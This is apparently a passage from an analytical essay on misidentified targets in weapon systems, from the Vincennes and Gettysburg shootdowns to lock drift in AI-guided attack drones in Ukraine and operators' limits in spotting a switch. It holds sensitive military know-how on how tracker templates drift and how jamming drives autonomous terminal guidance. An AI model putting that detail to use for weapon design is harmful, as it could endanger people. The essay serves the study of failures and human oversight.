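The spoken answer included speed and altitude but not distance and direction, which would have revealed the error. During the next minute, the enlisted sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the airliner was climbing the whole time. Rogers ordered the missiles fired shortly after 10:24, and they hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

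The missiles hit the aircraft Rogers meant to hit. The central mistake was a classification error, in which the crew took an airliner for a fighter. Two wrong matches contributed to that error: the military reply that the supervisor attached to the airliner's track and, if Rogers's account is right, the answer about 4474. In video-tracking terms, the airliner had a track break, though the radar never lost it, and the number 4474 had an identity transfer. A question about the target moved with the number, rather than permission to attack it. One command error was that Rogers's air-defense adviser did not check the altitude on the display in front of him.

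### How much the number mattered

Fogarty attributed no role to the track number. The US Department of Defense report states that no two vehicles had the number 4131 at the same time and that a "track crossover problem did not occur". This finding does not address the confusion that Rogers described, which involved 4474, a number that two aircraft had in succession. Fogarty's timeline includes the look-up of 4474 at 110 miles but does not connect it to the reports of a descent.

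Fogarty instead attributed those reports mainly to stress and expectation, on the advice of two Navy medical specialists. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was already sure the aircraft was an F-14 coming to attack. Fogarty also considered simpler mistakes, such as the coordinator mixing up range and altitude, or reading out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes.

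The senior officers who reviewed the investigation report disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe also said the misattached IFF reply was not critical, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

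In the thesis, Dotterway reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Fogarty's, arguing that the most important cause was the crew's failure to notice that two aircraft were involved and that stress mattered less than the investigators had supposed. Dotterway took 18 altitudes that crew members remembered and compared them with the tapes, then removed the seven that were within 2,000 feet of the airliner's true altitude and two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine, from eight people, showed a descending aircraft, with a correlation of −0.84 between time and altitude. The recorded look-up of 4474 fit the same pattern, so Dotterway concluded that the eight had probably seen data from the American jet.

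That analysis is weaker than it looks. It removes the memories that match a climbing aircraft, so the rest are likely to show a descending one. The correlation also depends heavily on one person's memory of 12,000 feet at 10:22, and weakens to −0.46 without it. The crew remembered these altitudes with distances of 25 miles or less, but the display for 4474 would have shown about 110 miles. Track 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the look-up, before most of the low altitudes that people remembered. Three of the nine memories give exactly 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced another crew member's memory of that figure to the airliner's fall, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

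The speeds that crew members remembered are better evidence for Dotterway's view. Two of them recalled 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots, while the tapes show the American jet at 448. A falling airliner or a mix-up of range and altitude seems unlikely to have produced those numbers.

The question isn't on any recording because the ship didn't tape its internal voice circuits. Investigators also couldn't recover what Captain Rogers and the senior officers beside him had done at their consoles. The evidence for the question is therefore Rogers's own memory, and he had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the answer on a computer. Even so, he told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle.

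Cox presents the exchange about track number 4474 as fact but doesn't say how much of the outcome it explains. The same account describes a crew already convinced that an F-14 was coming, and video showing shouting and confusion on board. It also reports that other officers on the scene blamed Rogers's aggressiveness for putting the ship in that position.

The wrong track number can explain only part of the decision to fire, because the crew had labeled the aircraft an F-14 by 10:20 and the ship had announced its intention to engage by 10:21, both before anybody looked up 4474. But Rogers held fire at 20 miles, so a report of a fast descent would have arrived while he was still deciding. Expectation and the wrong number can also reinforce each other. A crew that expects an attack has little reason to question an answer that describes one, and the coordinator kept reporting a descent after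 4474 had left the system. The evidence for the misattached reply is much stronger than for the captain's question, and the reply affected the crew's judgment earlier.

### A jet taken for a missile

In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American forces shot down a Navy F/A-18 with Patriot missiles and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot is a ground-based system that can attack aircraft and incoming missiles. Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

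The false missile track could have arisen in two ways. The radar may have followed the jet accurately while the system or its operators misclassified it as a missile. A radar can also produce a track where there is no object, and an interceptor sent toward that track may lock onto a real aircraft nearby. This would be a misassociation, because a decision about one supposed object would have been carried out against another. Central Command's conclusion describes a misclassification, but operators would also report having seen a missile if the error was a misassociation.

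Agreement among three stations is strong confirmation only if they got their information independently. Three radars that separately measure a missile's speed and path provide three pieces of evidence, but a false track that one station creates and sends to the other two is still only one. The same caution applies to the Vincennes, where several people believed an aircraft was an F-14 after hearing it identified as one on the same voice circuit.

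The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. SpaceNews reported that the board thought the system had too much autonomy and its operators should have had more say in choosing targets. The board also found that combat identification had worked poorly and that forces couldn't combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors. Poor identification is a classification problem, the failure to combine data is a track correlation problem, and the amount of autonomy is a matter for commanders. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

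An earlier Patriot shootdown had a different cause. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew destroyed a British Tornado and killed both airmen. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the system misidentified the jet because its IFF transponder had failed. This was a classification error that followed from missing information, since the jet sent no reply that could have been attached to the wrong track.

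### Friendly jets without a friendly label

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet after both crew members had ejected, and rescuers recovered them. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire on it, according to the Air Force Times account of the investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025.

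The Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defense. Hours earlier, the group had struck Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Operators on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They had the two jets labeled "unknown", then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Link 16, one of two systems that should have prevented this, is a newer military data network that lets aircraft report their own position and identity. It had been unreliable on the Gettysburg for weeks, and on the evening of the shootdown it was down for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the ship fired, so the outage alone can't explain the mistake. But the investigators also listed a continuing fault in the messages aircraft use to identify themselves.

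The other system was IFF, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of its recurring faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the newest military mode didn't appear, and some replies weren't "correlating with CEC". CEC, or Cooperative Engagement Capability, is a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. With that last fault, a friendly jet could answer correctly and still appear on the shared picture as a track without a friendly reply. The faults were intermittent, so the list doesn't establish which of them hid the two jets' identity that night.

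The ship changed shifts as the jets returned, and the new operators didn't know that IFF was failing, The Washington Times (2025) reported. This made the lack of a reply look more meaningful than it was. Suppose, using invented figures, that a working system fails to show a reply from one friendly jet in 100, and a faulty one from half of them. A cruise missile never replies. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by 100 if the system works, but only by 2 if it is faulty. Operators who wrongly believe the system works will therefore be far too confident that the contact is a missile.

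The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had problems too. Even so, according to The Washington Times, the report found "multiple data points" that should have shown the operators that the jets were friendly.

The IFF fault was a failure of association, but it missed a correct match, whereas the Vincennes's supervisor had made a wrong one. Treating the jets as cruise missiles was a classification error. Most of the other failures were command errors. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew hadn't taken part in planning the strike on Yemen. Nobody properly reported the system failures up the chain of command. After somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the carrier group's watch officer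 gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion across the group. This short summary doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. At the press briefing on the reports, however, a Navy official said that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers. Another said correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown had cost more than $55 million, according to TWZ.

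The investigators blamed the captain, Justin Hodges, despite the faulty equipment. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's combat center couldn't help restore it. They judged the decision to fire wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him and called it "neither responsible nor prudent", but said people at several levels could have prevented it. Hodges left the post in January 2025.

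Fogarty had judged Rogers by a more lenient standard. The 1988 report found that Rogers acted prudently given the information he used, much of which came from subordinates and was wrong. It also acknowledged that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Under the Gettysburg standard, the computer's data would have counted against Rogers, because they showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code.

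## Weapons that follow a target after the operator's choice

The missiles that the Vincennes fired hit the aircraft its captain had chosen. But a weapon that steers itself can switch from the chosen object to another, because its seeker (the camera or radar in its nose) has to keep matching what it senses to the target. On a drone with a camera, the operator places a cursor on truck A and flips a switch. From then on, the drone attacks whatever it is locked onto, even if that is no longer truck A.

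### What the weapon stores

Engineers call this task single-object tracking. The software saves the part of the image under the cursor as a template, in the form of pixels or an appearance feature. In the next frame, it searches the area around the last position for the best match, moves its box there and steers the weapon toward the match. It repeats this many times a second until impact.

A tracker that follows every vehicle in view has some protection against switching from truck A to another vehicle, B, because a detection it assigns to B's track can't also go to A's. Many single-object trackers treat B as background, so the lock can move to B if B matches the template better than A does.

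A template also goes out of date. A truck a kilometer away may cover only a few dozen pixels, but it fills the picture just before impact and may look different from above. Many trackers therefore keep adding new views to the stored appearance. This helps them follow A through shadows and turns, but if the box slips onto B, they start adding views of B.

### How a lock drifts

*Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a tracker that follows people from the air on very low-power hardware. Each time the software accepts a match, it updates the stored appearance by combining 98 percent of the old version with 2 percent of the new match. If the tracking box moves to a different person who looks similar enough to be accepted, the original person's share of the stored appearance after $n$ frames is roughly $0.98^n$. At 30 frames per second, that share falls below half after 35 frames, or just over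 a second, and to about 16 percent after three seconds.

The paper describes a "classic template-drift failure", in which a tracker gradually moves its lock to a false detection. To prevent this, the software updates its template, the stored appearance of the target, at a faster rate of 5 percent per frame only when a separate check finds that the object moves like a human. That should keep a bush from taking over the template, but the check can't distinguish one person from another. If the lock moved to a second person, the software would replace half of the stored appearance in 14 frames.

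The box can also shift gradually from one object to another. Suppose truck A stops beside truck B and the box takes in a corner of B. The template then includes a little of B, so the best match in the next frame lies slightly closer to B. As this repeats, the box can move onto B without any single step large enough to look like an error.

Other trackers keep a small set of past images instead of one blended template. SAM 2, a video model from Meta that many recent trackers build on, stores the first frame and the six most recent ones. A person marked the target in the first frame, and the software marked it in the other six. SAM 2 normally replaces the oldest of the six with each new frame. At 30 frames per second, all six would show truck B a fifth of a second after the lock moved. The first frame would still show truck A, but that helps only if A and B look different.

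### When the target disappears

A tracker that loses its target needs rules for how far to search and which candidate to accept. The system in *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air--Water Robotic Tracking* (2026) widens its search as its estimate of the target's position becomes less certain. If that fails, it ranks candidates by visual confidence, fit with the expected motion and similarity to stored images. The best candidate must remain reliable for several frames before normal tracking resumes. Passing this test doesn't make the candidate a new template, and the first template never changes.

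*Moving Like a Human* uses a riskier method. After eight failed matches in a row, the software freezes the template and accepts a detection whose similarity score exceeds 0.65. It also accepts any detection, whatever it looks like, that stays within four standard deviations of the predicted position for three consecutive frames, and builds a new template from it. The second rule is there because the target's appearance may have changed too much to match the old template.

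At the bridge, this second rule would let the lock switch to truck B. B comes out close to A's predicted position, stays close to it for a tenth of a second and becomes the new template. Requiring three frames filters out random false detections, which rarely last that long, but it doesn't filter out a real truck driving down the road.

Some trackers use written descriptions of their targets as well as images. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) describes a drone-following tracker trained on both. A description can keep a lock from moving to a different kind of object, but "white pickup" doesn't distinguish one white pickup from another.

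### How well trackers resist lookalikes

Researchers call an object that resembles the target a distractor. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) introduces DiDi, a test set for measuring how well trackers handle distractors. It contains 180 video sequences, selected from 808 existing ones because at least a third of their frames contained large areas resembling the target. In one, SAM 2.1, an updated version of SAM 2, is following a zebra in a herd. Another zebra partly hides it, and the tracker switches to the wrong animal and stays on it.

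Ordinary benchmarks understate this weakness. The tracker ODTrack beat another, SeqTrack, by 2 to 6 percent on three common benchmarks but by 15 percent on DiDi.

SAM 2.1 generates three outlines for the target in each frame and uses the one with the highest score. Videnović and colleagues found that shortly before a failure, a lookalike already appears in one of the two rejected outlines. Their memory saves these frames, with the target marked as target and the lookalike as background. They also stopped storing frames in which the target is missing. *SENTRY* (Alansari, Michael and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before anything enters the memory. It traces each candidate outline back through the last ten frames and picks the one whose path best fits the target's recent path.

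The table gives results on DiDi. EdgeTAM is a version of SAM 2 designed for phones. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and also reflects how closely the outline fits the target.

| Tracker | Overall score | Frames tracked successfully |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1, largest model | 0.649 | 88.7% |
| SAM 2.1 with distractor memory | 0.694 | 94.4% |
| The same with SENTRY's check | 0.705 | 95.6% |
| EdgeTAM | 0.566 | 82.1% |
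| EdgeTAM with distractor memory | 0.591 | 85.8% |

The distractor memory cut the share of frames in which the largest model failed from 11.3 to 5.6 percent, and SENTRY reduced it to 4.4 percent. A frame also counts as a failure if the tracker loses the target without following anything else, so these percentages are not rates of lock transfer. Nearly a third of the sequences come from an underwater benchmark, which makes the figures weak evidence of how often a tracker would fail when following a truck on a road.

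Which frames the software saves in memory greatly affects its performance. When Videnović and colleagues saved every frame with a suspected distractor, the overall score fell from 0.667 to 0.644, but saving such frames only while tracking seemed reliable raised it to 0.694. The software measures reliability by its confidence and by whether the outline has kept a steady size. If tracking moved cleanly from truck A to an identical truck B, both measures could look normal, and the software might then save A as the distractor to avoid.

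SENTRY's check has a similar gap. Ten frames last a third of a second in ordinary video, and the trucks may be under the bridge for longer. The software would then compare the candidates with positions it predicted while it couldn't see the target, and in the example those predictions favor B. Alansari and colleagues also show a case where every tracker they compared lost a tiny target that had been out of view for about 100 frames.

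The trackers with the best results need more computing power than a cheap drone carries. SAM 2.1's largest model with SENTRY processes about 33 frames per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor. On an iPhone, SAM 2 runs at 0.7 frames per second and EdgeTAM at 15. Combat drones often run their software on small hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). EdgeTAM may therefore be a better guide to what these drones can run than the trackers at the top of the table, though makers rarely publish which tracker they use.

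### Locking before and after launch

With lock-on before launch, the seeker locks onto an object while the weapon is still on its launcher, so the operator can check that it is the right one. If it is, the weapon can follow the wrong object only if the lock later moves. With lock-on after launch, the weapon flies to an area and its seeker then searches for an object that matches the target description. The seeker can lock onto the wrong object at the start and track it without error, as the analysts did with the white Corolla in Kabul.

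A small attack drone doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it usually locks on in flight but the pilot selects the object while watching through its camera. The important question for identity is whether a person sees the particular object that the seeker locks onto.

A test in western Ukraine left more of that decision to the weapon. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes how a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car with its own camera. Rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and reached the car. Pictures from several angles describe a target better than one small image patch does, but the car could have driven away during those 20 minutes.

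### Three missiles that hit something else

This problem arose in missiles with radar seekers long before drones had image recognition. An older radar seeker detects a ship or an aircraft as little more than an echo with a direction, a distance or speed, and a strength.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. The pilots hoped to hit an aircraft carrier. An Exocet flies toward the position it received before launch and turns on its own radar only for the last part of the flight, so the pilots could not know what the radar would find. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that create false radar echoes. The attack destroyed the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies, and killed 12 men.

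Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British carrier group, later gave the now usual British account that the chaff drew the missiles away from Ambuscade and they then locked onto the Atlantic Conveyor. That would be a transfer of lock. But the pilots had fired at radar echoes without identifying the ships. If one of those echoes was the Atlantic Conveyor, the seekers may have followed the echo the pilots chose, and the error would have been the pilots' belief that it was a carrier.

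On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 broke up over the Black Sea on its way from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian forces in Crimea were firing at target drones that day. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in several former Soviet states, concluded that a Ukrainian S-200 missile had destroyed the airliner. An S-200 steers toward a ground station's radar signal reflected off the target. In the most common reconstruction, another missile had already destroyed the drone, and the S-200 flew on toward the airliner, which was much farther away in roughly the same direction.

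Ukraine's military at first denied responsibility. The defense minister later resigned, and the government paid the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Ukrainian courts rejected the airline's claim for damages, and experts in those proceedings disputed that an S-200 had hit the plane.

On 10 May 2020, an Iranian missile hit the Iranian support ship Konarak during a naval exercise in the Gulf of Oman, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. Iranian state television said the Konarak had placed a practice target and stayed too close to it. News reports named the frigate Jamaran as the ship that fired, and some said the missile had locked onto the Konarak instead of the target. The navy called it an accident but gave no detailed technical explanation. The seeker may have switched from the target to the ship, or locked onto the ship first.

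### Automatic final guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Axe (2026) reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine added this capability to short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Since the spring of 2026, the fixed-wing drones have attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Keeping a lock on one truck in a convoy is hard because the trucks may look similar and drive close together in the same direction.

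In most systems that outsiders have described, a person still chooses the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains the steps for the VGI-9, which drone makers called one of the most widely used:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target through its camera, with an enlarged view in the corner of the screen.
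2. The pilot visually confirms the target and switches on the lock.
3. The drone steers itself toward the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments.

Jamming is the main reason for this design. Portable Russian jammers can cut the link between pilot and drone within 200 to 300 meters of a valuable object, so the pilot locks on from outside that radius and the drone flies the rest of the way on its own. In some conditions, the video also reaches the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a fast vehicle hard to hit under manual control.

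The New York Times describes an attack of this kind on a building near the Russian border. The pilot handed control to a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the link dropped during its descent. The drone continued and hit the building. Staying on the right target is much easier with a building than with a vehicle in a convoy, because a building doesn't move and similar vehicles can overtake each other.

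Drones can also now fly farther alone. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a module that attaches to other makers' drones, and it had supplied more than 50,000 of them to frontline units by the end of 2025. Early versions could take control of the drone 400 meters from the target, and the summer 2025 version could do so at 2,000 meters. On a longer approach, the target is smaller in the image when the pilot selects it, and other vehicles have more time to pass in front of it.

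### What the lock holds on to

Simple systems lock onto a pattern of pixels and can lose a vehicle when it drives into shadow. Newer ones recognize the object, so they can keep tracking a vehicle as it passes through shadows or along a line of trees. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes such software, told the Kyiv Independent that this was among its biggest improvements. It should reduce the number of lost locks, but if the software loses its target and recovers by looking for a vehicle, it may lock onto the wrong one.

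Object recognition can also affect the choice itself. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who said that the guidance system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he places his aiming point when the car is two or three kilometers away, the system "will already adjust to it". This helps when the pilot's aim is slightly off and only one car is nearby. If two cars are near the point, the software may have to pick one, and it could lock onto the wrong one from the first frame.

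Cheap cameras limit what any of this software can tell apart. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Those are classification problems, but the same poor image would also hide a dent or a number plate, which might be the only visible difference between truck A and truck B.

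Users have reported other limits. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology still "raw". The manufacturer said it had trouble following moving targets and couldn't recognize targets 500 meters away through the cameras on small attack drones. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press said it handled moving vehicles poorly, especially on uneven ground. The manufacturer spoke in May 2025, before the spread that Axe describes, so newer systems may do better.

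Russia's best-known drone of this kind is the Lancet. Its maker, ZALA, says the operator points to an object and the drone then keeps tracking it on its own (www1.ru, 2025). Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes videos from late 2023 in which a border appeared around the target with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stayed on the target until the strike.

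Some systems leave the choice of the particular object to software. A Ukrainian ministry told Euromaidan Press (2026) that operators fly certain long-range drones to a designated grid square, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. After Lancet debris fell in central Kyiv, retired Ukrainian major Oleksii Hetman said in TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* that such drones work without outside control signals. TSN adds that they search for targets using stored images. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

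When a person has authorized an area and a kind of target rather than a particular vehicle, the lock can't move away from the operator's choice in the same sense. A drone that attacks any matching truck in that area has followed the instruction. The risk is that a truck matches the stored images but isn't one the commander had in mind.

### What the hit rates leave out

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military organizations and companies. Azhnyuk reported a similar improvement to the Kyiv Independent, from 20 percent to 80 percent, based on preliminary results from one brigade that uses his company's products.

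Neither account includes a figure for how often the drone hit the object the pilot had selected. Suppose that 80 of 100 drones hit a vehicle, but eight of those 80 hit a vehicle near the selected one. If a unit counts every enemy vehicle it hits, the success rate is 80 percent, although only 72 drones hit the vehicle the pilot selected. These figures are invented, but no published data rule them out. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, which makes it even harder to tell a near miss from a change of target.

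Demonstrations have the same gap. The New York Times watched NORDA's drone chase a black SUV through farmland for half an hour. The drone kept closing in whatever the driver did, but the SUV met no traffic and passed no parked cars. The chase showed whether the software could follow a moving vehicle, but didn't test whether it would stay on the same vehicle when others were nearby.

### Looking for a documented transfer

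In the closest public case, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armored vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's description of footage from late January 2024. SOFX, a military news site, also mentions a Lancet whose lock shifted from a vehicle to debris, but it may be describing the same video.

Even this case is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* points out that in Lancet videos generally, a box around the target doesn't show whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the object for a human pilot. If a person was steering, the miss could have been a piloting error. Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation of how the Lancet's guidance performed could exist.

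No public source seems to document a confirmed case in which an AI-guided drone's lock moved from the selected vehicle to another. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such switches don't happen. A drone that has lost its link sends no video of its last seconds, and the explosion usually destroys any recording on board. A second drone may film the impact, but its crew could identify a switch only if they knew exactly which vehicle the pilot had selected. Both armies also choose which videos to publish.

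The side that fired has little reason to investigate either. *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (www1.ru, 2026) lists ZALA's claimed hits, including three pickup trucks with personnel, a minivan and two trucks. If an operator had selected one truck and the drone had hit another, the list would look the same.

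## Whether a human supervisor can notice a switch in time

A strike usually destroys any evidence that the lock had moved, so the best chance of catching a switch is for somebody to see it happen. Suppose the operator who authorized a strike on truck 41 is still watching when the two white pickups come out from under the bridge, and the software gives pickup B the number 41. Both before and after the bridge, the screen shows a white pickup in a box with the number 41 and a score of 0.97.

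The score measures only whether the box contains a vehicle, so a switch to B won't by itself lower it, and the score could rise if B is in better light. Asking the system for more information doesn't help if the question uses the track number. The speed and position the system gives for track 41 will be accurate for B, just as the answer about track 4474 on the Vincennes was apparently accurate for a different aircraft.

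The operator therefore has to notice the switch in the picture itself, by following the trucks by eye or by spotting a difference between them.

### Knowing the targets but not which is which

Psychologists study this ability with a task called multiple-object tracking. Several identical discs appear on a screen, and a few are briefly marked as targets. All the discs then move for several seconds, and the viewer has to pick out the targets. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, analyzed results from 17 people who tracked four of eight discs for four seconds. The participants picked all four correctly in 97 percent of trials at the slowest speed and 82 percent at the fastest.

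This version of the task doesn't ask which target is which. Pylyshyn (2004), in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, gave each target an identifier, such as a number or a starting location, and asked participants for it at the end. They were poor at this even when they had tracked the targets successfully. According to Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, tracking accuracy in Pylyshyn's experiment was 70 percent after ten seconds but identification accuracy was only 30 percent, so participants correctly identified fewer than half of the targets they had tracked.

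Pylyshyn's participants tended to lose track of which object was which when objects came close together, and they confused two targets with each other more often than a target with a nontarget. If operators do the same, an operator told to follow both trucks may be more likely to mix them up than one told to follow truck A and ignore truck B.

Ayare and Srivastava ran two experiments. In the first, 13 people tracked between one and eight targets among 14 identical circles for five seconds. They identified targets about as accurately as they tracked them when there were up to three, but clearly less accurately when there were four or more. In the second, which resembled a shell game, 12 people first found the highest speed at which they could track the circles without error. The circles then changed places at that speed but always stayed well apart. In trials where they lost no target, people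 mislabeled about 6 percent of targets when there were two, 15 percent when there were three and 20 percent when there were four. The result for two targets was too uncertain to rule out chance.

An operator can mix up two targets in memory even when the software makes no error. For example, he may follow two trucks correctly and still misremember which one had the mortar.

### Trucks that look different

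Identical discs are an extreme case, since most vehicles differ in some visible way. Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues, in *Tracking unique objects*, used cartoon animals that stayed visible while they moved. People could track the locations of 2.3 to 3.4 targets, but only 1.4 to 2.6 when they had to know which animal was where.

Familiarity with the objects helps people keep track of which is which. Pinto, Howe and colleagues (2010), in *The more often you see an object*, asked eight people to follow four cartoon animals among four others for 2 to 12 seconds. People located the animal they were asked about roughly 64 percent of the time when the animals changed from trial to trial, and about 81 percent of the time when the same animals appeared in every trial. An operator who has watched truck A for twenty minutes may therefore do better than a colleague who has just taken over, provided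 truck A looks different from truck B.

*Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, puts the usual limit at three or four objects when people follow them as a set, and one or two when they must also know which is which. An operator who has authorized a strike on a single truck and has nothing else to do is within that limit, but works in harder conditions than the participants in these experiments, who know that a test is coming within seconds and can see every object the whole time. The operator may watch through a moving camera for hours without a single switch, then lose sight of both trucks just when one happens. If the trucks look the same and change places under the bridge, the video shows no sign of the switch, and the operator has to guess which truck is the target, as the software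 did.

### Watching software that is usually right

The tracker also gives the operator less reason to follow the truck by eye. *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* describes experiments in which people could hand part of a multiple-object tracking task to an algorithm. As its title indicates, they were more willing to do so when they had a second task.

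Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this bias can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. Missing an identity transfer is an error of omission, because no alarm goes off and the operator does nothing.

Supervisors can be more likely to miss a switch when the tracker is reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews evidence that both experts and novices monitor automation too little, especially if it rarely fails. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A more reliable tracker can still reduce the number of missed switches. In a hypothetical example, an upgrade cuts switches from 10 to 2 per 1,000 crossings but raises the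 share that operators miss from 40 to 80 percent, so missed switches fall from 4 to 1.6.

People also rely more on automated help when a task is hard, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study in which participants categorized shapes. If this holds for tracking, operators will rely on the track number most when two similar trucks meet, which is also when the tracker is most likely to assign that number to the wrong truck.

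Most experiments on automation in military tasks test whether people accept wrong advice, which is easier to measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when the AI's recommendation was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

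This suggests that training can reduce automation bias, although the researchers can't show that training caused the difference. The result is less informative about trackers because the cadets made their own identification before they saw any advice, while a supervisor sees the number 41 from the start and may never form a separate opinion. Kahn and colleagues also point out that their design couldn't measure errors of omission.

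Fatigue may make supervisors worse at judging when they are wrong. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats in sonar images of the seafloor. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four search sessions, three of them with software that circled possible targets. As they tired, their accuracy with the software stayed about the same. But their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less, although its performance hadn't changed. They searched still images for up to three hours at a time, so the study can't show how quickly a tired operator would react to a moving truck.

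### One person, many drones

The problem grows when one person supervises several drones. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold.

Suppose an operator checks ten video feeds in turn, for four seconds each. When a switch happens, the operator has a 1 in 10 chance of looking at the affected feed. Otherwise, the wait until that feed's next turn averages 18 seconds, so the average delay overall is about 16 seconds. By then, the trucks may be well past the bridge and look normal.

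*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a new display for supervising drones, explains that separate camera feeds, data panels and maps make it hard to keep a coherent picture of the fleet. It also describes fan-out, an estimate of how many drones one person can control, based on how long a drone can work without attention and how long each interaction takes. If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle roughly six. This estimate is too high if drones can make errors without showing that they need attention, as when a drone starts following truck B but still appears to be working well.

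Tests of swarm monitoring may also miss this problem. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), one drone vanishes from a moving swarm during a seven-second clip, and the viewer has to report its color. The researchers use this task to measure how many drones a person can track, and note that software could often flag a real drone failure automatically. Software could often flag a track break too, but it could not often flag an identity transfer.

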